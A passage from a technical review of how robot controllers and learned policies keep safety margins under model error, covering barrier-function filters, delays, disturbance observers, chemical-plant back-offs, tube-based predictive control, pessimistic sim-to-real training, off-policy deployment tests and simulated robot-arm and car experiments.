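Engineers often add a *slack variable*, which lets the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty when no command satisfies it. The filter then always returns a command, but Dean and colleagues note that the relaxed filter may not enforce the limit.

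The alternative is to look for one command that satisfies the plain condition at every state the robot might be in. For the wall robot this gives the same 3 cm back-off, since the worst possible state is the one nearest the tape. The two approaches behave very differently around obstacles. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar and could be slightly left or slightly right of centre. Steering left is correct in one case and wrong in the other. No steering command suits both, so the robot slows down or gets stuck.

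*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared the approaches in simulation. In one task, a point robot had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm, with position errors of up to 50 cm and 1,000 starting points at each error level. A filter that tightened at the estimate and adapted to the error bound had no collisions for errors up to 20 cm, but collided at 30 cm and above. A filter that covered the whole set reached the goal slowly, and some of its runs timed out after 20 seconds.

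On a simulated quadrotor with an error level of 0.3, the ordinary barrier filter failed in 17.7 per cent of runs, and the adaptive filter that tightened at the estimate failed in 15.7 per cent. The whole-set filter had no failures, although 2 per cent of its runs timed out. It took 45 milliseconds per control step, about a hundred times as long as the ordinary filter. That would limit it to about 22 updates per second on the computer used. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' original filter. Rober and colleagues argue that a valid barrier function of that type may be difficult or impossible to find when the error is large.

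The paper's own filter splits the condition into two parts. It assumes the worst case over all possible states for the part that does not involve the command, but uses the estimate to decide which way to steer, so the robot never has to steer in two opposite directions at once. The filter had no failures in either simulation. However, the estimated steering direction may be wrong. After choosing a command, the filter can check whether that error could matter, and the guarantee holds only if the check shows that it could not.

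A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained neural network. It was faster and less cautious, and also had no failures in simulation, but it has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues then tested this version on a four-legged robot.

### When the command arrives late

Kolathaya and Ames cite real collisions between flying robots whose barrier-function filters were supposed to keep them a minimum distance apart. Delays in sensing and actuation caused the collisions.

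Part of the lateness comes from digital control itself. The theory assumes that the command changes continuously, but a real controller reads the sensors, calculates a command and holds it until the next update. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, start from an earlier *sampled-data* condition for this case. Its extra term is

(l₁/l₂) × (exp(l₂T) − 1)

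where T is the time between updates. The constant l₂ measures how quickly the model's prediction of dh/dt can change as the robot moves. The constant l₁ combines a similar figure, which also includes αh, with the robot's top speed. For short update times the term is roughly l₁T.

For the wall robot, the term is exactly α × top speed × T. With a top speed of 0.5 m/s and 50 updates per second, it is 0.02 m/s, equivalent to a back-off of 1 cm, which is the distance the robot covers at top speed between two updates. The wall robot doesn't need the term. Without it, the robot covers a fraction αT of the remaining distance during each interval, so an otherwise ideal robot never crosses the tape unless T is more than half a second. The general formula is cautious because it has to cover the case of a robot moving at top speed right next to the limit.

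Oruganti and colleagues combine the update time with sensor error and an external disturbance. If the wall robot has all three, with the figures used so far, the back-off is

- 3 cm for the sensor error,
- 1.1 cm for the time between updates, during which the robot may also be driving too fast,
- 2.5 cm for the speed error.

The total is 6.6 cm. An accurate robot would stop that far from the tape.

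A longer delay between command and motion needs another method, because commands already in transit will move the robot regardless of what the filter does next. The filter can allow for them by *prediction*, which means subtracting the distance the robot will travel under those commands from its latest position and applying the barrier condition to the result. If the model is exact, each new command then suits the robot's position when it takes effect, and the delay no longer affects safety. The filter cannot prevent a violation if the commands already in transit will carry the robot over the tape.

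Prediction relies on the model that may be wrong. If the wall robot has a delay of 0.25 seconds and drives up to 0.05 m/s too fast, the predicted position can be off by 0.05 × 0.25 m, or 1.25 cm. The designer has to add this to the 2.5 cm for the speed error itself, for a total margin of 3.75 cm. With no margin, a constant speed error of 0.05 m/s would leave the predicting robot 3.75 cm past the tape, compared with 2.5 cm if there were no delay.

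A simpler method is to treat the delay as an input disturbance, as in the truck simulation. The disturbance is the difference between the command sent now and the older one the robot is carrying out. This method needs no prediction, but δ must be at least as large as the largest change in command during the delay. If a filter cuts the commanded speed by 0.2 m/s within that time, δ must be at least 0.2 m/s, four times the speed error in the example.

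### Estimating the error while the robot runs

All the terms so far allow for the largest possible error at every moment. A *disturbance observer* estimates the actual error, so the filter needs a reserve only for what the estimate misses. The observer runs the model alongside the robot and compares the two. If the wall robot keeps getting ahead of its model, the observer raises its estimate of the speed error until the model keeps pace.

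van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give a bound on the error that remains after a time t:

remaining error ≤ δ exp(−βt) + (ν/β)(1 − exp(−βt))

Here β is the gain, which sets how quickly the observer corrects its estimate, and ν is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change. The first part, the error in the initial estimate, dies away over time, leaving the second, which comes from the estimate lagging behind a changing disturbance.

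With β = 5 per second and a constant speed error of 0.05 m/s, the remaining error after one second is at most 0.0003 m/s, so the wall robot's reserve shrinks from 2.5 cm to about 0.2 mm. If the speed error can also drift by 0.02 m/s every second, the remaining error levels off at 0.004 m/s, and the robot needs a reserve of about 2 mm. An accurate robot benefits too, because its observer finds no error and the filter lets it move almost up to the tape.

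A higher gain would reduce the lag, but it would also amplify sensor noise. Van Wijk and colleagues note that their observer assumes a perfectly known state. In this design, the estimate is β times the gap between the measured position and an internal reference. A jitter of 1 mm shifts the estimated speed error by 5 mm/s at β = 5 and by 50 mm/s at β = 50, which is as large as the error the observer is meant to find.

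The bound also requires the disturbance to change at a limited rate, but when a gripper hits a surface, the force on it jumps almost instantly, so there is no useful value of ν. An observer with β = 5 needs about 0.14 seconds to register half of the jump. If the gripper keeps moving at 10 mm/s for that long against a surface with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, the contact force rises by another 140 newtons.

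During a smooth approach through free space, the observer detects little disturbance and the filter reduces its reserve, so the reserve is smallest just before contact. A robot that may hit something therefore needs a separate allowance for the impact, such as a lower approach speed.

### Where the bounds come from

The most common objection to all these guarantees is that they depend on numbers nobody knows for certain. The proofs assume values for δ, η or ν, but an engineer has to guess these values or measure them on a running robot.

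In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) chose an error bound of 0.4 m for a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, after comparing its camera-based position estimates with more accurate references. They estimated most of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope, which can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it. Rober and colleagues likewise set the error bound for their four-legged robot to cover a sensor offset they had added and a drift they had seen in earlier runs.

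In simulations, Dean and colleagues set the filter to tolerate an error of 0.2, but the largest error during the run with a learned camera model was 0.201. The robot stayed safe, but the theorem strictly did not apply. They also note that machine learning theory usually bounds a model's average error, whereas a barrier guarantee needs a bound at every state. They offer a partial solution, a rule for collecting more training images where the barrier condition tolerates less error, but someone has to estimate the constants in that rule.

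Learned policies make the problem worse. A bound measured while an operator drives the robot gently may not hold at the speeds and positions an optimised policy reaches. In Thind and colleagues' process-control experiments, a margin that covered randomly drawn settings gave little protection to the settings an optimiser had chosen.

Input-to-state safety best addresses this objection, because its guarantee weakens gradually when the bound is wrong. The floor h* scales with the square of δ. If the wall robot's true speed error is 0.1 m/s instead of 0.05, the guaranteed floor with ε = 20 moves from 0.6 cm past the tape to 2.5 cm past it. The designer can calculate this shift in advance and decide whether it would be acceptable. The measurement-robust guarantee has no comparable formula for an error larger than η, although the wall robot itself would overshoot only by the amount the error exceeds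 η.

Many errors, such as bell-shaped sensor noise, have no hard maximum in any case, so any finite η is a choice about probability.

### When the motors cannot meet the condition

A stricter condition requires more from the motors, possibly more than they can deliver. With ε = 20, the wall robot's cap at the tape is −0.05 m/s, so the robot has to be able to reverse at 5 cm per second. If it has no reverse gear, no permitted command satisfies the condition within 2.5 cm of the tape.

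Many designers deal with this by trial and error, or by clipping the command to what the motors can do. Clipping cancels the guarantee, since the clipped command may no longer satisfy the condition. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, work out exactly when a solution exists:

ε(h) ≥ ‖L_g h‖²/(L_f h + αh + σ)

where σ is the most that the motors can add to dh/dt. The bottom of the fraction is the total available for keeping the robot safe, and it has to be positive. If it is negative, even the plain barrier condition has no solution, and no choice of ε will help.

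For the wall robot, σ is its top reversing speed. If that speed is 2 cm per second, ε must be at least 50 at the tape, and the formula for h* then puts the guaranteed floor 1.6 cm past the tape. Weak motors therefore limit how small the guaranteed overshoot can be.

Li and colleagues choose ε₀ and k for the tunable version before the robot runs. They check the inequality at sampled points throughout the safe set, with an allowance for the gaps between points, and a small optimisation program then finds suitable values. They simulated a car that can brake at 6 m/s² following one that brakes at 4 m/s². A hand-tuned version of the earlier method commanded accelerations outside the limits. Clipping those commands brought them within the limits but left a much larger gap to the car in front. The new method stayed within the limits and kept the smallest gap of the four versions tested, without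 a collision.

The theorem is more convincing than this numerical check. The check requires every safe state to lie within a set distance of a sampled point, and the example uses 2,000 points with a distance of 0.1. In the units stated, covering the whole range of gaps and speeds that finely would take millions of points. The check also covers only the safe set, but the guarantee lets a disturbed robot go slightly outside it, so a designer would have to extend the check to that strip. For example, the wall robot with ε = 20 needs to reverse at 6.25 cm per second at its guaranteed floor, compared with 5 at the edge of the safe set.

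Another way to respect motor limits is to use a *backup controller*, which performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that the motors can always carry out. At each step, the filter simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and permits only commands that keep it available. van Wijk and colleagues add a disturbance observer, use its current estimate in the simulation, and require the simulated path to clear the safety limit by enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. They prove that this filter keeps the robot safe within the motor limits, provided that the backup controller can hold the robot in a small safe region against the worst disturbance. Cosner and colleagues use backup manoeuvres with uncertain position measurements, but leave to future work the general question of whether a solution exists.

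### The price of planning for the worst

The 6.6 cm back-off for the wall robot covers the case where the sensor overstates the distance and the robot drives too fast, both by the maximum amount. This combination is rare if the errors are independent, but the robot keeps the extra 6.6 cm on every approach. On a robot with many joints and sensors, the worst-case errors can add up to a margin so large that the robot is too cautious to be useful.

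Oruganti and colleagues suggest replacing the general formula with a calculation of the states that the robot can reach before the next update. This makes the margin less conservative and keeps the guarantee, but it requires more computing. Tunable terms and observers also make the margin less conservative, but they need further assumptions about how the disturbance enters or how quickly it changes. A learned term like that of Rober and colleagues reduces the conservatism most but loses the guarantee.

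The margin can also hinder the robot less than the objection suggests. In the quadrotor simulation with an error level of 0.3, successful flights took 4.50 seconds on average with the ordinary filter and 4.58 seconds with the split worst-case filter, while the failure rate fell from 17.7 per cent to zero. However, that quadrotor had open space around a single obstacle. In a gap only a few centimetres wider than the robot, a back-off of 6.6 cm on each side would stop it from getting through.

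## Tightened constraints and pessimistic training

Barrier functions act while the robot runs. A designer can also tighten the limit before planning or training starts, so that the optimiser settles at the tightened limit and leaves a margin before the real one. Chemical engineers calculated this margin, called a back-off, long before researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

### Back-off in chemical plants

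A chemical plant usually earns the most when it operates at several of its limits, where disturbances push it over them. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, define the back-off as the distance between the plant's actual operating point and the point that would be best without disturbances. The size of the back-off depends on how strong the disturbances are and how well the controller damps them.

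Their method treats disturbances as random noise with a known variance. It uses a linear model of the plant and its controller to calculate how the plant's variables scatter around the operating point. The scatter forms an ellipsoid, which the method extends to two standard deviations in every direction for 95 per cent confidence. The operating point must be far enough inside the limits for the whole ellipsoid to fit within them.

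Suppose the wall robot must hold its position near the tape while small random pushes disturb it. If its controller corrects errors at a rate of 1 per second and its position scatters with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the back-off is 2 cm, or two standard deviations. The variance is inversely proportional to the correction rate, so a controller four times as fast halves both the standard deviation and the back-off.

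Two standard deviations correspond to 95 per cent confidence for one variable, but a two-standard-deviation ellipse in two variables contains only about 86 per cent of states. A state outside the ellipse does not necessarily break a limit. Both percentages apply to a single moment, and a plant that runs for months has many chances to cross a limit. Nabil and colleagues list measurement noise and modelling error among the causes of violations, but their calculation covers only disturbances, and they assume that the controller knows the plant's state exactly.

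### What a back-off costs

The multiplier λ, the reward gained by relaxing a limit by one unit, also gives the price of tightening it. For a small back-off b,

loss ≈ λ × b

Suppose the tape is 20 cm from the wall, and a robot that stops d centimetres from the wall earns a reward of 100 − 0.05d². At the tape it earns 80, and stopping each further centimetre back from the wall lowers the reward by about 2, so λ = 2.

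| Back-off | Loss predicted by λ × b | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| 3 cm | 6.0 | 6.45 |
| 6.6 cm | 13.2 | 15.4 |

The rule underestimates the loss for large back-offs, because this reward falls faster the further the robot is from the wall. If the limit is inactive, λ is zero and a small back-off doesn't reduce the reward.

With several limits, the losses add up, and the multipliers show where better control is worth most. Suppose the robot also has a force limit with a multiplier of 0.1 per newton. A new controller that reduces the back-off at the tape by 1 cm but needs 10 newtons more back-off on force cuts the loss by 2 units at the tape and adds 1 unit on force. Nabil and colleagues therefore choose the controller and the operating point together. Their loss formula has a linear term, which is the sum of multiplier times back-off over the active limits, and a quadratic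 term for settings that no limit fixes.

### Tube-based predictive control

Model predictive control uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again. Like a trained policy, the planner operates right up against its limits. *Tube-based* predictive control keeps the plan a worst-case distance from those limits, whereas Nabil and colleagues set the distance as a number of standard deviations.

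The designer divides the work between two controllers. The planner moves an imaginary robot that follows the model exactly, and a simple feedback controller steers the real robot towards the imaginary one. Suppose model error can push the two apart by at most w in each control step, and the feedback removes a fraction k of the gap per step. If they start together, then

gap ≤ w/k

because at that distance the feedback removes as much as the error can add. The real robot therefore stays inside a tube around the planned path. The designer tightens every limit by enough to cover the tube, and any plan that respects the tightened limits keeps the real robot within the true ones.

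If a wall robot runs ten control steps per second with a speed error of up to 5 cm per second, the error adds at most 0.5 cm per step to the gap between its planned and actual positions. If feedback removes a fifth of that gap at each step, the gap never exceeds 2.5 cm, so the planner treats the tape as 2.5 cm closer than it is. A barrier filter with α = 2 per second needs the same back-off because it corrects errors at the same rate.

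The method also tightens the motor limits. Here the feedback may need up to 5 cm per second to close the gap, so a robot with a top speed of 50 cm per second can plan with only 45. Reserving this speed avoids a problem with barrier filters, where the motors may be unable to carry out the command needed for safety.

Sensor error makes the tube wider and the reserve larger. With a position error of up to 3 cm, the tube grows to 5.5 cm, and the feedback may need 17 cm per second because it also reacts to the false readings. Faster feedback narrows the tube but reacts more strongly to those readings. Removing the whole gap in one step would shrink the tube to 3.5 cm, but the feedback could need 65 cm per second, more than the robot's top speed.

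Like a barrier filter's back-off, a wide tube can close off a narrow gap. The guarantee holds only if w covers the largest error the robot will meet, so on a robot whose errors grow with speed and load, a single value of w will be much too large for slow, lightly loaded movements.

### Finding the back-off by simulation

Nabil and colleagues can calculate the scatter directly because their model and controller are linear. A neural-network policy has no such formula, but a designer can simulate it many times and count the violations. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, build this into a training loop:

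1. Train a policy with no back-off.
2. Simulate it 1,000 times under randomly drawn conditions. For each constraint and time step, set an initial back-off equal to the gap between the constraint's average value and a high percentile.
3. Multiply these back-offs by a scaling factor for each constraint and retrain the policy, with a penalty for breaking the tightened constraints.
4. Simulate the new policy and count the runs that satisfy every original constraint throughout.
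5. Use the results so far to choose new scaling factors, and repeat from step 3 until the share of successful runs matches the target.

Retraining is necessary because a policy changes its behaviour when the limit moves. If the wall robot scatters by 1 cm around the tape, the initial back-off for a 99 per cent target is 2.3 cm. A policy retrained with that back-off may approach faster and brake later, which changes the scatter, so the designer has to measure it again. Each round starts from the previous policy, and the examples took at most 13 rounds.

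The success rate measured over 1,000 runs is an estimate, so the method compares the target with a lower confidence limit on that rate. Supporting a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence requires that no more than two of the 1,000 runs fail.

The case study is a simulated bioreactor in which microorganisms produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The policy controls the light and the inflow of nitrate. It must keep the nitrate concentration below a limit and the amount of product below 1.1 per cent of the biomass. In one version, the designers know the equations, but the starting concentrations and three of the parameters vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent for each parameter. In the other, the policy trains on a statistical model fitted to only eight batches of data.

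| | Target | Runs within limits, no back-off | Runs within limits, with back-off | Final product, no back-off | Final product, with back-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Model learned from data | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The back-off reduced the product by about 2 per cent with known equations and 11 per cent with the learned model. The learned model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, and the simulation draws each next state from the model's likely range. Uncertainty about the plant therefore adds scatter to the simulated states. The two versions also differ in their noise and their targets, so lack of knowledge may explain only part of the difference in lost product.

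To extend the method to mismatch between plant and model, the designer puts the suspected mismatch into the simulation, and the loop finds a back-off large enough to cover it. The method cannot cover mismatch that the simulation leaves out. For example, if the wall robot's back-off of 2.3 cm accounts only for random scatter, but its real sensor always overstates the distance by 1 cm, the robot will cross the tape in about 9 per cent of approaches instead of 1 per cent.

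The confidence calculation also assumes one policy and one independent set of runs, but the loop tests new policies until one passes. If each of 13 unsuitable policies had a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 13 per cent. A final check on fresh simulations would remove this problem.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) applies the back-off when the controller picks an action. One neural network predicts the reward of each possible action, and a separate network for each constraint predicts the worst violation that will follow. The controller takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted violation plus the back-off is at most zero for every constraint. The back-off has to cover the networks' prediction errors as well as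 variation in the plant's behavior.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Many robotics teams prepare policies for the real world by domain randomisation, which means training in many simulators with varied friction, mass and other properties. Under a cost budget, the policy then has to meet the budget on average across the simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails even though every simulator is nearly right. A policy chooses between two actions that may lead to a rewarding but costly state. If the error is one percentage point, the actions' chances of reaching that state are 51 and 50 per cent in every simulator, but 52 and 51 per cent in reality. If the budget allows 51 per cent, training picks the first action because it earns more reward, and the policy breaks the budget in reality. Adding more simulators with the same bias would not help.

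SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γ/(1−γ)] × L × D

where

- γ is the discount factor;
- L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the robot's state;
- D is the distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the simulators and the situations that the policy visits in them. (For random outcomes, it is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one set of outcomes has to move to match the other.)

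With γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 99. Suppose moving the wall robot 1 cm raises its expected future cost by at most 0.1, so L is 10 per metre. A simulator error of 1 mm per step then adds at most 0.99 to the cost, which is a small part of a budget of 25 but almost all of a budget of 1. Because D depends on where the policy goes, the policy can reduce the extra term by avoiding manoeuvres that the simulator predicts badly.

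Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with disagreement between simulators. At each training step, randomised simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR calculates the variance of these predictions, multiplies it by a pessimism weight and adds the result to the cost. The rest of the training stays the same. If the wall robot brakes hard, simulators with different floor friction predict different positions and the penalty is high, whereas gentle braking leads to similar predictions and a low penalty.

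Unlike a back-off, this penalty depends on how uncertain a movement is, not on how close the robot is to the tape, so hard braking in the middle of an empty room draws the same penalty as hard braking near the limit. The penalty also uses up part of the budget at every step where the simulators disagree. With a budget of zero, a policy would qualify only if the simulators agreed perfectly wherever it went.

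The guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. As and colleagues show that a large enough weight achieves this under certain assumptions. The most important is that the real robot behaves similarly to the average of the randomised simulators, which requires the simulators together to give some probability to everything the real robot might do. If none of them includes motor lag, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be small where the error is large. The theorem contains a leftover term for this mismatch, and adding simulators does not shrink it.

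Two other assumptions matter more than they seem to. Halving the distance between predictions cuts the variance penalty to a quarter, so the proof needs a minimum amount of scatter in the predictions. The proof also needs a finite L. The usual cost is zero before the tape and one beyond it, which makes the expected cost jump at the tape, so strictly no finite L exists. A cost that rises gradually near the tape would avoid this jump.

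The theory does not give a usable value for the pessimism weight either. When Tangri and Calliess used SPiDR as a comparison method on three simulated tasks, they started with weights of 7, 0.66 and 120, which made the average penalty about as large as the highest cost per step. They ended up using 0.1, 0.1 and 5, which they chose by deploying policies in several sampled versions of the target environment and comparing safety and reward. This is harmless in simulation, but on a real robot it would mean trying out policies that might be unsafe. Even so, As and colleagues' SPiDR policies stayed within their budgets on a real remote-controlled car and a real four-legged robot.

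### Testing a new policy on an old policy's records

Dejavu, a deployment test by Tangri and Calliess, evaluates a new candidate policy using recorded runs of a safe older policy, the baseline, so it does not require an accurate simulator. The baseline keeps control of the real robot until the candidate passes.

The estimate reweights the baseline's runs. Suppose the baseline brakes at a certain point in 80 per cent of approaches and otherwise crosses the tape, which has a cost of one. Its average cost is 0.2. A candidate would brake there in 60 per cent of approaches. Runs without braking are twice as likely under the candidate (40 per cent instead of 20), so each counts double, and the weighted average cost is 0.4. This is the candidate's true expected cost, although the candidate has never driven. When a run has many decisions, its weight is the product of their individual weights.

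The test then keeps a running score that starts at one and rises when the weighted costs are lower than an unsafe candidate's would tend to be. For an unsafe candidate, the chance that the score ever reaches 50 is at most one in 50. An engineer can therefore check the score after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it reaches 50, without weakening the guarantee.

A team that keeps improving its robot will run many such tests, so Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among them. The experiments allowed 7.5 per cent for the tests and another 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe. The probability that all deployed policies are safe is then at least 90 per cent, however many there are. "Safe" here means only that a policy's expected cost is within the budget.

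The guarantee has several conditions:

- The first baseline must be safe, and the team must not use its recordings to train or choose candidates.
- The baseline must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. A baseline that always brakes at the same point provides no information about a candidate that brakes later.
- The runs must be independent, and the robot and its surroundings must not change over time.
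- The combined weight of a run must never exceed a known maximum.

The last condition did not hold exactly in the experiments. The program cut off weights above about 2.7, which makes a candidate's estimated cost too low. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, 80 per cent of the total weight remained on average. If the share were 80 per cent at every step, the estimate could, under the theory, be too low by as much as 20, when the cost limit was 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because Dejavu stayed within its permitted rate of unsafe deployments in all three tasks, with 20 training runs each. That result is experimental evidence rather than a proof, and all three tasks were simulations, in which a second simulator with different physical parameters stood in for the real world.

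The amount of data needed depends on how far the candidate's cost is below the limit. With the settings for the running robot and a 2 per cent risk of error, a candidate one unit below the limit needs at least 2,100 recorded runs on average, and a candidate half a unit below needs at least 4,200. An edge-seeking policy whose cost is right at the limit could not be expected to pass with any amount of data. A team that wants to certify its policies therefore has to train them to a stricter limit than the real one, which is a back-off on cost.

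Collecting enough data may be the main obstacle on hardware. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps on the running robot over a whole sequence of tests. A real robot taking 50 control steps per second would need about 53 hours to collect that many.

### Certifying a back-off while the robot runs

A similar running score can test a back-off instead of a policy. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a barrier filter that predicts h one step ahead and subtracts a back-off from the prediction. After each step, the program records how far the true h fell below the prediction, and a back-off is sufficient for that step if it is at least that large.

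The robot starts with a large back-off that the designer already knows to be safe. Meanwhile, the program tests a list of smaller ones, each with a score (an *e-value*) that starts at one. In an example with a tolerated failure rate of 10 per cent, the score rises by 5 per cent after each step in which the back-off would have been enough and falls by 45 per cent after each step in which it would not. The program certifies the back-off when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 successes if there are no failures. Each failure cancels about 12 successes. If the true failure rate is never below 10 per cent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent.

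The data are collected while the filter runs, including in the places where the policy has driven the robot. This avoids the weakness that Thind and colleagues found in margins based on random settings. The program can also test all the back-offs at once and use the smallest certified one, because the proof limits the chance that any of the certificates is false. Earlier methods that adjust a back-off from incoming data guarantee only an average failure rate over time.

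A certificate shows only that the failure rate was low at some point in the past. To rely on it now, the designer must know a bound on how much the rate can rise when the robot's state, its commands or the disturbances change. That is a demanding assumption, as is the requirement for an initial back-off that always works and that the motors can always satisfy.

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per setting and no hardware tests. The controller received the true maximum size of the disturbance and a bound on how quickly its distribution could change. The tolerated failure rate was 30 per cent per step. In one setting, the version with the tightest risk bounds used an average of 52 per cent of the safe initial back-off and shortened the journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The version with the loosest bounds still used 97 per cent and saved almost no time.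 No certified version exceeded the tolerated failure rate in any run. Two methods that control only the long-run average exceeded it at some point in 65.5 and 99.5 per cent of runs.

A failure here means that h fell faster than the barrier condition allows, which does not necessarily take the robot over the limit. The tightest version failed in 7.4 per cent of steps, compared with none for the initial back-off. But at a tolerated failure rate of 30 per cent, the theory provides almost no information about collisions, because its bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100 per cent within five steps after the earliest possible certificate.

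A useful bound needs a much lower rate and therefore much more data. To keep the accumulated risk over 1,000 steps near 1 per cent, the rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent per step. Certifying that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 steps without a single failure, or 100 minutes at 50 steps per second.

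## Simulated robots with deliberately wrong models

In a simulator, a researcher can easily make one link of a robot arm 10 per cent heavier without changing anything else, or repeat the test on a hundred slightly different arms. Both are hard to do with real arms. The controller keeps its original model while the researcher alters the simulated robot, so any extra violations come from the mismatch.

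### An arm whose links have the wrong mass

In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) simulated the Z1, a small Unitree robot arm. The arm had to move its hand to a target near obstacles without hitting them or its own joint limits. Its controllers used model predictive control with plans that covered only a fraction of a second. Plans this short can look safe and still end with the arm moving too fast to stop in time.

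One controller had no protection against this. Another had to end every plan with the arm at a full stop. The rest used a learned safe set, in which a neural network estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely, given its pose and direction of motion. Because the network can be wrong, the designer reduces its estimate by a percentage as a back-off on speed.

In the first tests, every controller had an exact model of the arm, with 400 runs each. With plans of 75 milliseconds, the unprotected controller failed in almost 70 per cent of runs. The full-stop controller never failed, but it tracked the target poorly. With plans of 225 milliseconds, its combined penalty for tracking error and effort was more than 30 per cent above the best achievable. The best learned-set controller failed in under 2 per cent of runs once the speed back-off exceeded 30 per cent. Increasing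 the back-off raised the learned-set controllers' penalty only from about 15 to about 18 per cent above the best achievable. These penalties exclude every starting position from which any controller failed.

Lunardi and colleagues then introduced model error by randomly changing the mass and other inertial properties of each link by up to a set percentage. They ran 100 simulations at each error level. The margins were 1.5 mm around obstacles and 0.4 per cent of each joint's range, which is 0.7 degrees for a joint that turns through 180. Failures increased with the error. The full-stop controller was the safest but again tracked poorly. The next safest were two learned-set controllers that accept a plan if a suitable point along it, not necessarily the last, lies in the safe set.

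In another test, the error stayed at 10 per cent and the margins varied. Larger margins led to fewer failures. At small margins, the same two controllers had about 10 per cent fewer failures than the unprotected controller and those that checked only the end of the plan.

In this test, Lunardi and colleagues loosened the limits in the simulated world rather than tightening the controller's, which would have meant retraining the network for every margin. Generating its training data took about 72 hours. Because the controller aimed for the same limits at every margin, the test shows what a margin prevents but not how much performance the robot would lose by keeping it.

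The learned set helps because an accepted plan includes a point from which the arm should still be able to stop, but the set is only approximate. Lunardi and colleagues checked 100,000 states near its edge, and for 0.72 per cent of them their solver found no way to keep the arm inside the set. That share fell to 0.07 per cent under the loosest condition that still guarantees safety for one of the two best controllers. They argue that these two controllers fail less often because they need only weaker conditions.

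Their figures support this only partly. The other of the two best controllers relies on a condition that failed for 0.56 per cent of states, yet it had fewer failures than one of the end-of-plan controllers, whose condition failed for only 0.08 per cent. That end-of-plan controller may also have failed more because it can follow an old plan for up to 25 steps when it finds no new one, and an arm with the wrong mass drifts away from the old plan. The unprotected controller also lacked the emergency stop that these three controllers had, so the missing safe set may not explain all its extra failures.

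All these failure rates come from simulation. One of the two best controllers also ran on a real Z1, following a hand-held box past obstacles. It broke no limits, but the experiment did not vary the error or the margin. The controller planned from its own predictions instead of measured joint positions, because high joint friction interfered with feedback.

### Space lost around an obstacle

Oruganti and colleagues measured how much permitted space a robust barrier filter keeps a robot from using. Their simulated wheeled robot had to stay at least 5 m from the centre of an obstacle. Its position reading could be wrong by up to 0.5 m in each direction, a disturbance could push it at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction, and the controller updated ten times a second.

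An ordinary barrier filter let the robot come within 12 cm of the limit when the model had no errors, and let it cross the limit when the errors were added. With the robust filter, the robot had no violations in 100 runs with random errors, but it typically came no closer than about 2.7 m to the limit. The paper reports an average loss of 32.6 m, but that figure is a difference in h, which is a squared distance here. The loss in actual distance is about 2.5 m.

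Even with this method, the less conservative of the paper's two, the closest of the 100 runs stayed 1.1 m outside the limit, so the margin was larger than necessary in those runs. But a designer cannot tell from 100 runs with random errors how far they could safely reduce it.

### Wrong mass compared with wrong sensor readings

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies on a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium that drives to goals past hazards. The team trained one policy with each of four learning algorithms and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in each setting. An episode counted as unsafe if its total cost exceeded 100.

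The safest policy came from an algorithm that enforces a cost budget. When GS and colleagues scaled the car's mass and friction by factors between 0.75 and 1.25, this policy's rate of unsafe episodes stayed between 2.7 and 3.5 per cent. Sensor noise had a much larger effect:

| Change to the simulation | Unsafe episodes | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 28.9 | 23.6 |
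| Physical properties randomised at the 50% level | 3.6% | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Commands delayed by five time steps | 2.6% | 28.5 | 18.6 |
| Sensor noise at 5% of each reading's range | 11.3% | 32.9 | 0.5 |
| Sensor noise at 10% of each reading's range | 14.0% | 37.5 | −1.1 |

A likely reason is that the policy observes the result of each movement and can correct for an unexpected mass, whereas sensor noise makes the correction wrong. The delay may have caused no harm because the car got less done, as its lower reward suggests.

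With 5 per cent noise, average cost rose by only 14 per cent while the share of unsafe episodes more than tripled. A designer who checked only the average against a budget could miss most of this change. The noise also removed much of the benefit of training with a budget. Two policies trained without a budget were unsafe in about 20 per cent of episodes, and 5 per cent noise did not raise that share.

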